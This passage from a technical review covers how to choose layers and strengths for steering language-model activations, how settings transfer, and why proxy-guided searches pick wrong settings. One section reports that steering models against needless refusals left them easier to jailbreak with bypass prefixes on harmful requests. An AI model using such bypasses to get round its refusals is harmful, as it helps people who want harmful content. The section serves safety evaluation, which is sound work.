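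With only 12 examples and 400 attempts, the search could easily find weights that suit those examples and nothing else. Han and colleagues address this by heavily penalizing settings that hurt the model on questions it already answers correctly. The score adds up the gains in log-probability on the wrong answers, typically 1 to 3 for each one that steering corrects. It subtracts 10 if the model becomes clearly less confident in a correct answer, and 20 if a correct answer becomes wrong. For example, a setting that gains 2 on each of three wrong answers but makes the model clearly less confident in one correct answer scores 6 − 10 = −4, which is worse than no steering.

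The penalties also make the score jump as the weights change. A Gaussian process with the smooth similarity function used here is poorly suited to such jumps, which may be one reason the search needs hundreds of queries.

Across nine tasks and three models, the method improved performance by 8.2% on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score on code questions from 59.1 to 72.3, while the best single vector reached 67.0. But the single-vector baseline chose from only 20 options (five vectors at four strengths each), so some of the difference may come from the method's larger search rather than from combining vectors. The results also don't show that 400 queries would be feasible, or necessary, for open-ended text.

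### When each rollout is a robot episode

Rollouts take even more resources in robotics, where each one is a complete attempt at a physical or simulated task. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steer models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They make most of the choices from activation measurements and use rollouts only for the last one.

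COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector. The matrix, called a conceptor, keeps directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. Miao and colleagues build one conceptor from successful episodes and another from failed ones, then combine them into a matrix C that favours directions found only in the successes:

h ← (1 − β) · h + β · C·h

β is the strength. The layer and the aperture, which controls how much of the variation a conceptor keeps, also need tuning. The full grid has up to 240 configurations per task, including several versions of the method. The staged procedure works as follows for a model called π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks:

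1. For each layer, compute the quota, the average share of each direction that C keeps. It was 0.016 at layer 0, 0.059 at layer 5, 0.092 at layer 11 and 0.082 at layer 17, so the procedure picks layer 11.
2. At that layer, measure the overlap between the success and failure conceptors, and keep apertures with an overlap between 0.85 and 0.95. Apertures of 0.5 and 1.0 qualify, with overlaps of 0.937 and 0.882.
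3. Run episodes at strengths of 0.1 and 0.3.

On three combinations of model and benchmark, this procedure tested 3–8% of the grid and reached 92–93% of the success rate of the best configurations. If every configuration needs 15 episodes, it reduces the work for one LIBERO task from 3,600 episodes to 270.

The percentages look less impressive when compared with the success rate without steering. The model GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59% of RoboCasa kitchen episodes without steering and 75% with the best version of COAST, so no steering at all would reach 79% of the best result. Reaching 93% means a success rate of about 70%, which is roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 59% to 75%.

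The layer rule is also weaker than one would expect from the averages. Miao and colleagues write that it matched the best layer on five of the ten LIBERO tasks, but in their list of settings it matched on four. Layer 5 was best on the other six. Layer 17 had the second-highest quota but was never best. Miao and colleagues say that choosing layer 11 over layer 5 typically lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points. That is hard to confirm with 15 episodes per configuration, because a success rate of 50% then has a standard error of 13 points.

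Some of the rules also depend on earlier sweeps. Miao and colleagues dropped a strength of 0.5 because it was harmful in preliminary experiments on the same benchmarks, although it was the best choice for one LIBERO task. A test on a new benchmark, with the rules fixed in advance, would better measure how much the procedure saves.

### Successive halving

All the searches so far spend the same amount on every setting they test. Successive halving starts many settings on a small budget, drops the worse half, and doubles the budget for the rest. For steering, the natural budget is the number of prompts. Starting with 32 settings and four prompts gives this schedule, if the search keeps the responses from earlier rounds:

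| Round | Settings | Prompts per setting | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 2 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 384 responses, fewer than four full evaluations of 100 prompts each. Testing all 32 settings on 64 prompts would take 2,048 responses. The search can also drop more than half of the settings in each round. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates and keeps the best third each time, which uses about as much compute as a dozen full runs instead of 81.

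Cutting the number of responses may not cut the time by the same proportion. A GPU generates many responses at once, so running four prompts takes much more than one twenty-fifth of the time needed for 100. To get the full benefit, the software has to run several settings in the same batch, each with its own vector and strength.

The method works because recognizing bad settings is easier than ranking good ones. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) makes this argument for choosing prompts, a closely related problem.

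For steering, suppose the difference between two settings' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts. With four prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 15 points. A setting that is truly 40 points better will then score lower only 0.4% of the time, but one that is 10 points better will score lower 25% of the time. Reducing that 25% to 0.4% takes 64 prompts. So the first round is good at removing settings that produce gibberish, but it can also remove the best setting.

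*An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) describes the trade-off. With a fixed total budget, starting more settings leaves less for each one, so good settings may be dropped too early, while starting fewer wastes effort on poor ones. *Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving several times with different numbers of settings at the start. One run might start 32 settings on four prompts, and another might start eight settings on 16 prompts. This takes more rollouts than a single run, but it protects against misleading early rankings.

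Early rankings can also reverse because the best strength can differ between prompts. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the strength that worked for one prompt produced gibberish for another. If the first four prompts are unusual, halving could remove the strength that suits most of the others. The first prompts should therefore be a varied sample, and every setting should be tested on the same ones.

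Limiting response length in the early rounds is riskier than limiting the number of prompts, because some responses start looping late. A setting that is slightly too strong could rank near the top in those rounds and fail only at the end, after better settings have been eliminated.

Limited evidence suggests that small samples are enough for choosing steering settings. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compared settings chosen on 100 examples with settings from a full search. The final scores were, respectively, 61.03 and 61.34 on one measure, 88.49 and 89.24 on another, and 22.00 for both on a third. This supports choosing settings on 100 examples, but provides little evidence on whether half the settings can be eliminated after four examples.

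*Topological Steering* (2026) comes closest to using staged elimination for steering. Its search tries a large batch of random configurations, keeps the top fraction, and then tests small variations of the survivors. Unlike successive halving, it ranks configurations by how well the activations separate rather than by judged responses, so it has the weaknesses of the geometric scores. Before comparing configurations, it repeats the unsteered run with many random seeds to measure the noise, a step that would be useful in any search. It later ignores any gain too small to distinguish from that noise.

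Successive halving could also start from a shortlist of layers. Three layers chosen by d′ and nine strengths make 27 settings, few enough to test each one on four prompts in the first round without a surrogate. The whole search would take fewer than 400 responses, compared with 5,000 for 50 full trials. The main risk is that the best layer isn't among the three, since later rounds can't add it.

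## Do good settings carry over to other prompts, concepts and models?

A researcher who has tuned steering for one concept can start by trying the same setting on the next. Within a single model, the best layers for earlier concepts are a rough guide to where to look. They carry over poorly to other models, although concepts that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in others. The best layer can also differ between prompts for the same concept, and choosing it for each prompt gives moderate gains, mostly on questions with fixed answers.

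### From one concept to another

Robertson and colleagues list the best setting they found for each of their 20 concepts on three models. The table summarizes those lists.

| Model | Layers | Median best layer | Range of best layers | Most common best layer | Range of best strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16 | 2–25 | 15 (six concepts) | 1.5–3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 30 | 28–49 | 30 (eight concepts) | 1.5–4.75 |
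| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 31 | 5–45 | 29 (four concepts) | 1.0–4.5 |

On Gemma 3 27B, layer 30 would be a reasonable default, since it is the best layer for eight concepts and within two layers of the best for 14. Llama 3.3 70B has no such default, because no layer is within two layers of the best for more than seven concepts.

The layers selected for a professional tone were the most extreme (2, 49 and 5 on the three models). These models probably write formally anyway, so almost any mild intervention gets a high score.

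The lists don't show how much utility the other 12 concepts would lose at layer 30, but the loss may often be small. Each entry is the best result from many noisy trials, so if several layers work about equally well, which layer came out best is partly luck. The loss was also usually small when the 15-layer shortlist missed the best layer, though the Golden Gate Bridge concept on Gemma 2 2B lost several points.

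Using one strength for all concepts looks riskier. Among the eight concepts that do best at layer 30, the best strength ranges from 2.0 to 4.5. Part of this spread comes from the vectors, which are a mix of ordinary averages and rescaled and filtered versions. For the three concepts that use the ordinary average, the best strength ranges only from 3.0 to 4.0.

*How Far Can You Steer?* avoids this mixture by using difference-in-means vectors throughout, for seven behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions. The best layers were much closer together. On Llama 2 7B, layer 11 was best for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five. The best layers ranged from 12 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 13 to 15 on Mistral 7B. It isn't clear whether the narrower spread comes from the consistent vectors, the question format or the choice of behaviours.

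*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports a wider spread of best layers for a specially filtered vector. On its Llama model, the best layer was 10 for refusal, 14 for sycophancy, 16 for sentiment and 20 for toxicity. But even at these layers, between 25% and 63% of the examples moved away from the target, so the results are weak evidence about which layers would work for a more reliable vector.

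Herbster and colleagues make strengths easier to compare by scaling each vector to the gap between the two classes at its layer. A strength of 1 then always equals one class gap, so it is reasonable to try the same range for honesty and compassion. They still ran a new layer sweep when they moved from Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen3.6 27B.

### From one model to another

Scaling a layer by the depth of the model doesn't make it carry over reliably. In the lists by Robertson and colleagues, the median best layer is 62% of the way up Gemma 2 2B, 48% up Gemma 3 27B and 39% up Llama 3.3 70B. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers on Qwen2.5 7B were 17–19 of 28. Copying layer 13 from Llama 2 would miss that range by four layers. Adjusting for depth would miss it by six, because layer 13 is about 42% of the way up Llama 2, which corresponds to layer 11 on Qwen.

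Concepts that do best at late layers on one model don't reliably do so on another. The rank correlation between concepts' best layers is 0.53 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, 0.05 for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 27B, and −0.20 for Gemma 3 27B and Llama. For example, graphical language does best at layer 45 of 80 on Llama but at layer 29 of 62 on Gemma 3 27B, where most other concepts do best at later layers.

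The best achievable utility is far more consistent across models. Its rank correlation is 0.76 between the two Gemma models, 0.88 between Gemma 2 2B and Llama, and 0.91 between Gemma 3 27B and Llama. A trial on a small model can therefore indicate that a concept will be hard to steer on a large one, but it can't identify which layer to use.

Some of this agreement comes from the judge. When Robertson and colleagues simply instructed Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic or self-deprecating, the coherence scores averaged only 46 and 48, while 14 of the other 18 concepts scored above 80. Concepts like these will have low utility on any model scored by the same judge. The models are also similar in how much of the variation in direction comes from the question, a share that is related to granularity and had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87 between models.

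*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers a way to screen concepts on a small model without steering it, using peak A_lin, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer. Peak A_lin on Qwen2.5 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with steering effects on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.85 with those on Llama 3.1 8B. Peak A_lin measured on the larger models themselves did only slightly better, at 0.90 and 0.91. Across all pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.88.

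The floor effect that inflates the single-model correlations probably inflates these figures too. A low peak A_lin on a small model may also mean only that the model is too small to have learned the concept. Only five of 23 concepts had a peak A_lin above 0.1 on Pythia 160M, compared with nine on Pythia 2.8B.

For behaviours without a single correct next token, such as sycophancy or apathy, the closest equivalent is to steer the small model and grade its responses. This takes longer but measures the behaviour directly.

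### From one prompt to another

Settings carry over well to new questions of the same kind. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected 109 settings on validation questions, where they raised the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on average. On new questions from the same datasets, the average gain was 12.4 points.

Sycophancy vectors had less effect on questions about a different subject from the one they were built on. Vectors built from questions about language processing were tested on political questions, and vice versa, with the layer and strength unchanged. In the nine cases where the vector had a clear effect on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the other subject.

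Carrying settings over to a different format was even riskier. When a judge rated sycophancy in free text from 0 to 4, the average moved as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But the average for hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

Even questions from one dataset can respond best at different layers. In this invented example, the numbers give the slope of the logit gap against steering strength:

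| | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Question B | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Either fixed layer gives an average of 1.2, while using the better layer for each question gives 1.9. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this difference on 13 multiple-choice datasets in *Where to Steer*. Using each question's best layer raised the average slope by 55% on Llama 2 7B and 86% on Qwen1.5 14B, compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen.

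Finding those layers requires the answer key, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a predictor, W2S, to do without it:

1. Steer each training question at every layer and several strengths, and record the layer with the steepest slope.
2. Convert the question into a vector with a text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector.
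4. For a new question, predict a layer and steer there.

With difference-in-means vectors, W2S raised the average slope by 19% on Llama 2 (from 1.26 to 1.50) and by 12% on Qwen (from 1.49 to 1.68), well below the possible gains of 55% and 86%. Many of the differences between questions may be quirks that can't be predicted from the wording. W2S also beat the fixed layer when extra text in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

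Changing the vector for each question helped more than changing the layer. Learn to Steer, which predicts a separate vector for each input, reached 2.10 on Llama 2 and 1.89 on Qwen at a fixed layer. Adding W2S raised these to 2.36 and 2.07.

The free-text results are harder to interpret. Gadgil and colleagues measured how steering changed the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative response, and W2S improved this measure in seven of eight comparisons. (The truthfulness averages for difference-in-means vectors are identical on both models, which may be a copying error.) A judge rated the generated text as fluent and coherent but didn't rate whether the behaviour appeared.

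Learning from judged responses would also take many rollouts. W2S uses 400 training prompts per dataset. Labelling that many at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take 24,800 responses at a single strength, or about 19 hours at the speed Robertson and colleagues report.

### Choosing several layers for each prompt

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended W2S to several layers. Their W2S-Multi also uses a text embedding to rank all the layers for each prompt. A second classifier predicts whether the persona-matching answer is Yes or No. The method then adds layers in ranked order and runs a short steered pass after each one. It stops if the predicted answer gains little probability or if Yes and No both become unlikely. It used 2.6 layers on average on Llama 3 8B and 1.8 on Aya Expanse 8B.

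On questions that left room for improvement, the ranker's top three layers captured 93% of the gain from the best possible three layers on Llama and 65% on Aya. On Llama, the advantage over fixed layers was larger when steering three layers than when steering one. With one layer, W2S-Multi averaged 87.0%, compared with 85.3% for the best fixed layer. With three, it averaged about 94%, while a fixed set of the three best single layers fell to 81.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding sets of layers that were harmful when steered together.

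The yes/no format may account for much of this success, because it allows two shortcuts that don't exist when the model writes freely. The fixed layers helped questions whose matching answer was Yes and hurt those whose answer was No, which suggests that the vectors also push the model towards the word Yes. A ranker can exploit this by learning which layers favour which word. The second classifier also picks the matching answer for 96.6% of the test questions, so a user could score highly on this task without steering.

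Nguyen and colleagues compared W2S-Multi with the standardized version of TopoSteer. Over five models and one to three steered layers, W2S-Multi averaged 81.25% and TopoSteer 78.90%. The complete runs for six tasks took an average of 15.9 minutes with W2S-Multi and 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer.

Like W2S-Multi, the direction-only version of TopoSteer doesn't need labelled steering runs. It averages 81.5% on the same tests, slightly above W2S-Multi, but only because of its result on Qwen2.5 3B. W2S-Multi does better on the other four models.

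W2S-Multi also did worse in this comparison than in its original paper, by Nelwan and Wicaksono. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 85.8% over one to three layers, compared with about 91% in the original. The two papers report almost identical results for the unsteered model and for LayerNavigator, so the difference probably comes from how the ranker was trained or applied.

Nelwan and Wicaksono's method also needs a new ranker for each new concept. They trained one for each trait and model and did not test whether a ranker works on others. SteerBoost remained useful on concepts that were not in its training data.

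### Adapting the strength to each token

Another option is to keep the layer fixed and let the strength vary. Herbster and colleagues do this with two methods that measure where each token's activation lies along the steering direction. They leave an activation alone if it is already on the desired side of a boundary, and otherwise move it in one of two ways:

- Steer-to-target moves it to a fixed point, μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples.
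- Steer-to-mirror moves it by 2α times its distance from the boundary, so α = 1 produces a mirror image on the other side.

Suppose the negative examples average −4 along this direction and the positive ones 4, with the boundary at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At α = 1, three tokens would move as follows:

| Starting position | Fixed strength | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
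| −6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

A fixed strength pushes the third token far beyond the positive examples, although it needed no help.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.3 70B with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Fixed strength and the two adaptive methods all scored roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, with coherence between 87 and 89. But steer-to-mirror lowered scores on tests of general ability the least, and fixed strength lowered them the most.

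The adaptive methods also carried over better to longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues chose the settings on single replies, then used them for five or ten turns. A fixed strength caused a lot of repetition within and between turns, and the adaptive methods caused much less.

Both methods still require a search to tune α and choose a layer. For honesty, the chosen layer was about the same as with a fixed strength.

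### Steering every layer

Steering all the layers at once would avoid choosing one, but it makes the strength harder to set. If K vectors have length one and an average cosine similarity of c, their sum has length:

√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Nelwan and Wicaksono measured an average similarity of 0.65 among the effective middle layers of Llama 3 8B. The table uses that value and does not account for how earlier interventions affect later layers.

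| Layers steered | Total push at strength 1 | Total push at strength 1/√K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 26 | 4.6 |

The last row is probably too high, because vectors from distant layers are likely less similar. Still, dividing the strength by √K, one of the two schedules Nelwan and Wicaksono tested, keeps the total constant only if the vectors are at right angles, so dividing by K is a safer starting point for similar vectors.

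Steering more layers at the same strength per layer quickly increased failures. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a severe failure whenever perplexity rose more than 100 above the unsteered model's. For alliance building on Llama, they found 30 severe failures with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Across both models, steering the fixed set of layers chosen with the answer key turned 12 right answers wrong when the set had one layer. With five layers, it turned 249 right answers wrong and corrected only 228 wrong ones.

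Extra layers often add almost nothing, even when the search can choose them freely. In a third of the best possible three-layer sets on Llama and 61% of those on Aya, the third layer was one of the model's lowest three, where steering has almost no effect. On Llama, such a layer added 0.02 percentage points, while a useful third layer from the middle of the model added 8.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tests steering at three single layers, three ranges of layers, and all layers. It uses the same grid of strengths for all seven choices, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too high when applied at every layer. A fair test would tune the strength separately for each choice.

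The evidence is better for steering two or three layers than for steering all of them. Gadgil and colleagues found that steering at W2S's top two or three predicted layers generally improved their free-text measure. Until someone shows that steering all layers works as well in judged responses, steering a few middle layers at reduced strength is a better hedge against choosing the wrong layer.

### Starting a search from earlier results

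The best settings found earlier are most useful as the first trials of a new search. Optuna normally begins with random settings, but a user can queue specific ones instead. The search can still try every other layer, so a bad guess wastes only one trial, whereas restricting the search to layers that worked before can exclude the best one.

The strengths need converting first to keep the relative strength the same. If an earlier concept worked at a strength of 3 and the new concept's vector is 60% as long at that layer, the matching strength is 3 / 0.6 = 5.

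For most of the concepts tested earlier, the best layer is close to one of a few well-spaced starting layers. On Gemma 3 27B, the best layer is within two layers of 30, 35 or 40 for 19 of the 20 concepts. On Llama 3.3 70B, it is within two layers of 27, 32, 37 or 43 for 17. These starting layers may fit a new concept less well, since they were chosen to fit concepts whose best layers were already known.

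Copying the setting from only the most similar concept would be less safe. Constant references to Google and constant references to the media have the same best setting on Gemma 3 27B (layer 30, strength 4.5), but on Gemma 2 2B the best layer is 25 for Google and 16 for the media.

The first trials should also include some random settings. TPE tends to search near its best results, so if all the first trials are around layer 30, it could take longer to find the best setting for a concept that works best at layer 49. With ten initial trials, five reused settings and five random ones would be a reasonable split.

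No one seems to have published a test of this approach for steering, but one would be fairly easy to run. Using the scores that Robertson and colleagues cached, someone could hold out one concept at a time, start its search from the best settings for the other 19, and count the trials needed to come close to the known best. Many of those trials would need no new rollouts.

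## When does a proxy-guided search pick the wrong setting?

The proxy measurements in the earlier sections usually lead to a usable setting. When they don't, it is often because they measure something other than what the user wants, such as single-letter answers when the user needs long ones. The best of many noisy scores is also usually too high, so the search may pick a setting that scored well by chance. If a search finds nothing, researchers may give up on a concept they could steer with another layer, strength or vector.

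### When the test differs from the task

Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much steering changes a behaviour. In the myopic-reward test by Hundia and colleagues, unsteered Gemma began some answers with "As", probably the start of "As a language model", instead of choosing A or B. Steering made it choose a letter, so part of the rise in accuracy from 24% to 98% came from the model giving an answer at all.

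Success in one format also doesn't guarantee success in the other. On Qwen, the best multiple-choice setting for survival instinct raised accuracy from 48% to 80%, but in free text, no setting with mean-pooled vectors did much better than the unsteered model. Nothing in the multiple-choice result indicated this gap, though the format may not explain all of it, because the vectors and the scoring also differed.

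Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference-in-means vectors on a more practical task, summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5, and tried to control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. The table shows average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles. A lower readability score means simpler language, which was the aim.

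| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Across the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction badly damaged the summaries, even though a strength of 2 looks far better than 1 when judged by sentiment alone. As strength increased, the models first made up facts that fitted the target. When steered towards positive sentiment, for example, they sometimes reported good news that was not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

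The first stage is harder to detect because a made-up event can appear in fluent, varied sentences. A repetition filter or a judge that rates only fluency would pass such a summary. Finding the error requires comparing the summary with its source. A multiple-choice test can't reveal either kind of damage because the model writes only one token. A check of the first few tokens would miss an invention in the third sentence.

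The risk also depends on which property is steered. Steering sentiment led to many more made-up facts than steering readability, probably because changing the tone often requires new content, while simplifying the language does not. A strength that is safe for steering style may therefore be too high for steering opinion or mood.

### Side effects outside the test

A harmful setting can pass even a full evaluation if the evaluation measures only the target behaviour and general quality. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) looked for changes in closely related behaviour. In one experiment, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In another, they steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training.

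One study tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the refusal experiment, it chose the strength using a score that rewarded answering harmless requests and penalized answering harmful ones. Most searches use a less careful target. On ordinary inputs, the steered models answered more of the harmless requests and usually still refused the harmful ones. Fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability also held up in most cases.

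The protection failed when the inputs changed. Goyal and Daumé prefixed the harmful requests with text designed to bypass the model's refusals, and the steered models were then less safe than the unsteered ones in all 20 combinations of model and method. The methods that most reduced unnecessary refusals often reduced safety the most in this test. In the second experiment, the steered models could still answer from memory when the prompt gave no information, but irrelevant or misleading information distracted them more easily.

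Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations. When the added text preceded harmful requests, their activations were close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more willing to answer harmless requests also made it more willing to answer harmful ones. Adding examples of correct refusals to the training data did not solve the problem. Goyal and Daumé also caution that tuning on requests of this kind may not protect against new ways of getting around refusals.

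A score such as d′ can't detect this damage, because it describes only the examples used to build the vector. Steered forward passes and short rollouts could reveal some of it, but only if the test includes the relevant inputs. The test also has to cover conversations of the relevant length. Herbster and colleagues chose fixed strengths on single replies, and those strengths caused repetition over several turns, which a test of single replies can't measure.

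Steering one property can change another even when the reverse isn't true. On Qwen 32B, Braun and colleagues found that steering summaries towards toxicity also made their sentiment more negative, while steering sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. Each vector therefore needs its own test for side effects.

### When bad text gets a good score

A judge told to look for a behaviour may find it in useless text. Hundia and colleagues' hallucination rubric gives the top score to a response that is "completely made up or false", which could also describe gibberish. Similarly, steering alone raised toxicity in the summaries only at high strengths, where the output was often just toxic words repeated over and over. A search that maximized the toxicity score would choose one of those settings.

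The judge can also exaggerate a gain by scoring the unsteered model's reply too low. In one example from Hundia and colleagues, unsteered Gemma replied that it was not capable of wanting rewards. The scale for short-sightedness runs from −5, for a firm long-term preference, to 5. This reply should have scored 0, for no clear stance, but the judge gave it −5. The steered reply scored 5, so the measured change was 10 points instead of 5.

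A fluency check removes gibberish, but if the judge is told to ignore relevance, a fluent answer to a different question would pass. Searches therefore need a quality score that covers relevance as well as grammar. They also need a rule for combining that score with the behaviour score, and this rule can determine which setting the search selects.

The table compares three rules on invented settings. The first multiplies the concept and coherence scores and divides by 100. The second takes their harmonic mean, 2 × concept × coherence / (concept + coherence). The third, which Herbster and colleagues use, picks the setting with the highest concept score among those that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. If the baseline's coherence is 98, the cutoff is 88.2.

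| Setting | Concept | Coherence | Product | Harmonic mean | Passes the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60.0 | 75.0 | No |
| B | 75 | 78 | 58.5 | 76.5 | No |
| C | 55 | 96 | 52.8 | 69.9 | Yes |

The product selects A, the harmonic mean selects B and the cutoff selects C. When two settings have similar products, the harmonic mean ranks the one with more balanced scores higher. Only the cutoff always rejects poor text, however strongly it expresses the concept, so it is the safest rule for text that people will read. But small errors in measured coherence can change whether a setting passes the cutoff. If coherence has a standard deviation of 20 points across 32 responses, its standard error is 3.5 points, and a setting with a true coherence of 90 would fail about 30% of the time.

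Averaging the concept and coherence scores across responses before combining them can also overrate a setting. Suppose half of a setting's responses express the concept perfectly but are gibberish, while the other half are perfectly coherent but lack the concept. Both averages are 50, and so is their harmonic mean, although none of the responses is any good. Taking the harmonic mean for each response before averaging gives 0. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, combines the scores this way.

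Sometimes the quality score penalizes the concept the search is trying to induce. Robertson and colleagues' coherence rubric requires an answer with no hallucinations for a perfect score, but it also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Coherence still averaged 86 when they simply instructed Gemma 3 27B to hallucinate, so the contradiction may have done little harm, but it averaged only 60 for sycophancy. A search on the combined score could therefore select mild sycophancy over the stronger form the user asked for.

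Which setting scores best can also depend on the judge. Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from 39 steering settings for each concept. All three judges gave the same setting the top score for nine of the 20 concepts, and each chose a different setting for four. The best scores were still highly correlated across judges, so the judges usually agreed on which concepts looked easy to steer.

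### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that a search tests 110 settings on 32 prompts each, and that every setting truly succeeds half the time. The average setting will succeed on 16 prompts, but the search reports the best one. If F(k) is the probability that one setting has at most k successes, and the results are independent, then for m settings:

P(best has at least k successes) = 1 − F(k − 1)^m

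The binomial distribution gives F, and the table shows the result for the full search and for a shortlist of 15 settings.

| Successes out of 32 | One setting | Best of 15 | Best of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | 10.8% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| At least 22 | 2.5% | 32% | 94% |
| At least 23 | 1.0% | 14% | 67% |
| At least 24 | 0.35% | 5% | 32% |

Adding up these probabilities for every k from 1 to 32 gives the expected number of successes for the highest-scoring setting. It is 23.1 (a 72% success rate) for 110 settings and 20.9 (65%) for 15. The full search therefore appears to beat the shortlist by seven percentage points, even though all the settings are equally good.

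A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer and is easier to adapt:

expected best rate ≈ p + z · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true success rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is the average maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of z is about 2.54 for the full search, with 110 draws, and 1.74 for the shortlist, with 15. The square root is 8.8 percentage points, so the inflation is about 22 points for the full search and 15 for the shortlist.

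Every setting usually answers the same prompts, which reduces the inflation. An easy prompt raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help one setting beat another. If ρ is the correlation between two settings' results on the same prompt, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the expected best rates fall to about 66% for 110 settings and 61% for 15. With ρ = 1, all settings get the same score and choosing between them adds no inflation. That score can still be several points too high or too low if the prompts happen to be easy or hard, but the error mostly cancels when the score is compared with the unsteered model's on the same prompts.

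Real settings differ in quality, so these figures are closer to a worst case. The inflation is small if one setting is much better than the rest, and larger if many are nearly tied for best. When settings are nearly tied, a worse one can also rank first by chance.

Hundia and colleagues choose settings on validation prompts and measure them on separate test prompts, which avoids inflating the reported scores. Robertson and colleagues report the best utility on the same 100 questions that guided the search. They point out that picking the best of five prompts on those questions gives an optimistic result, and the same is true of picking the best of 50 steering trials. Suppose ten of the trials were truly tied for the best, and scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. The winner's score would then be too high by an average of 4.6 points if the trials' errors were independent,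 or 3.3 points if their correlation ρ was 0.5.

### Why a correlated proxy can miss the best setting

Choosing by a proxy avoids some of this noise but adds error of its own. Suppose that the proxy and the true utility follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of r. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of utility, a setting whose proxy score is x standard deviations above average has an expected utility of:

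μ + r · σ · x

Suppose utility has mean μ and standard deviation σ across settings, and its correlation with the proxy is r. Among m settings, the highest proxy score is on average z standard deviations above the mean, so the expected utility of the chosen setting is μ + r·σ·z. Choosing by true utility would give μ + σ·z. The expected gain over an average setting is therefore r times as large when choosing by proxy as when choosing by true utility.

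Suppose 22 layers have an average utility of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. For 22 draws, z is 1.91, so the best layer has an expected utility of 82.9. A proxy with a correlation of 0.56 picks a layer with an expected utility of 72.8, which is 56% of the possible gain over the average layer. The recovery share measures gain over the unsteered model instead, so if the unsteered utility was 45, the recovery share would be 73%. A proxy can thus have a respectable recovery share without being very good at ranking layers.

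The rule also assumes that the proxy is equally informative among good and bad settings. The next example breaks that assumption.

| Layer | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 7 | 90 |
| 6 | 8 | 86 |
| 7 | 9 | 82 |
| 8 | 10 | 78 |

The correlation is 0.91 because the proxy separates the four useless layers from the four useful ones, but it ranks the useful four in exactly the reverse order. It picks layer 8, which has a utility of 78, over layer 5, which has 90. The average layer has a utility of 67, so the proxy gains 11 of the 23 points available over the average, or 48% rather than the 91% implied by the correlation.

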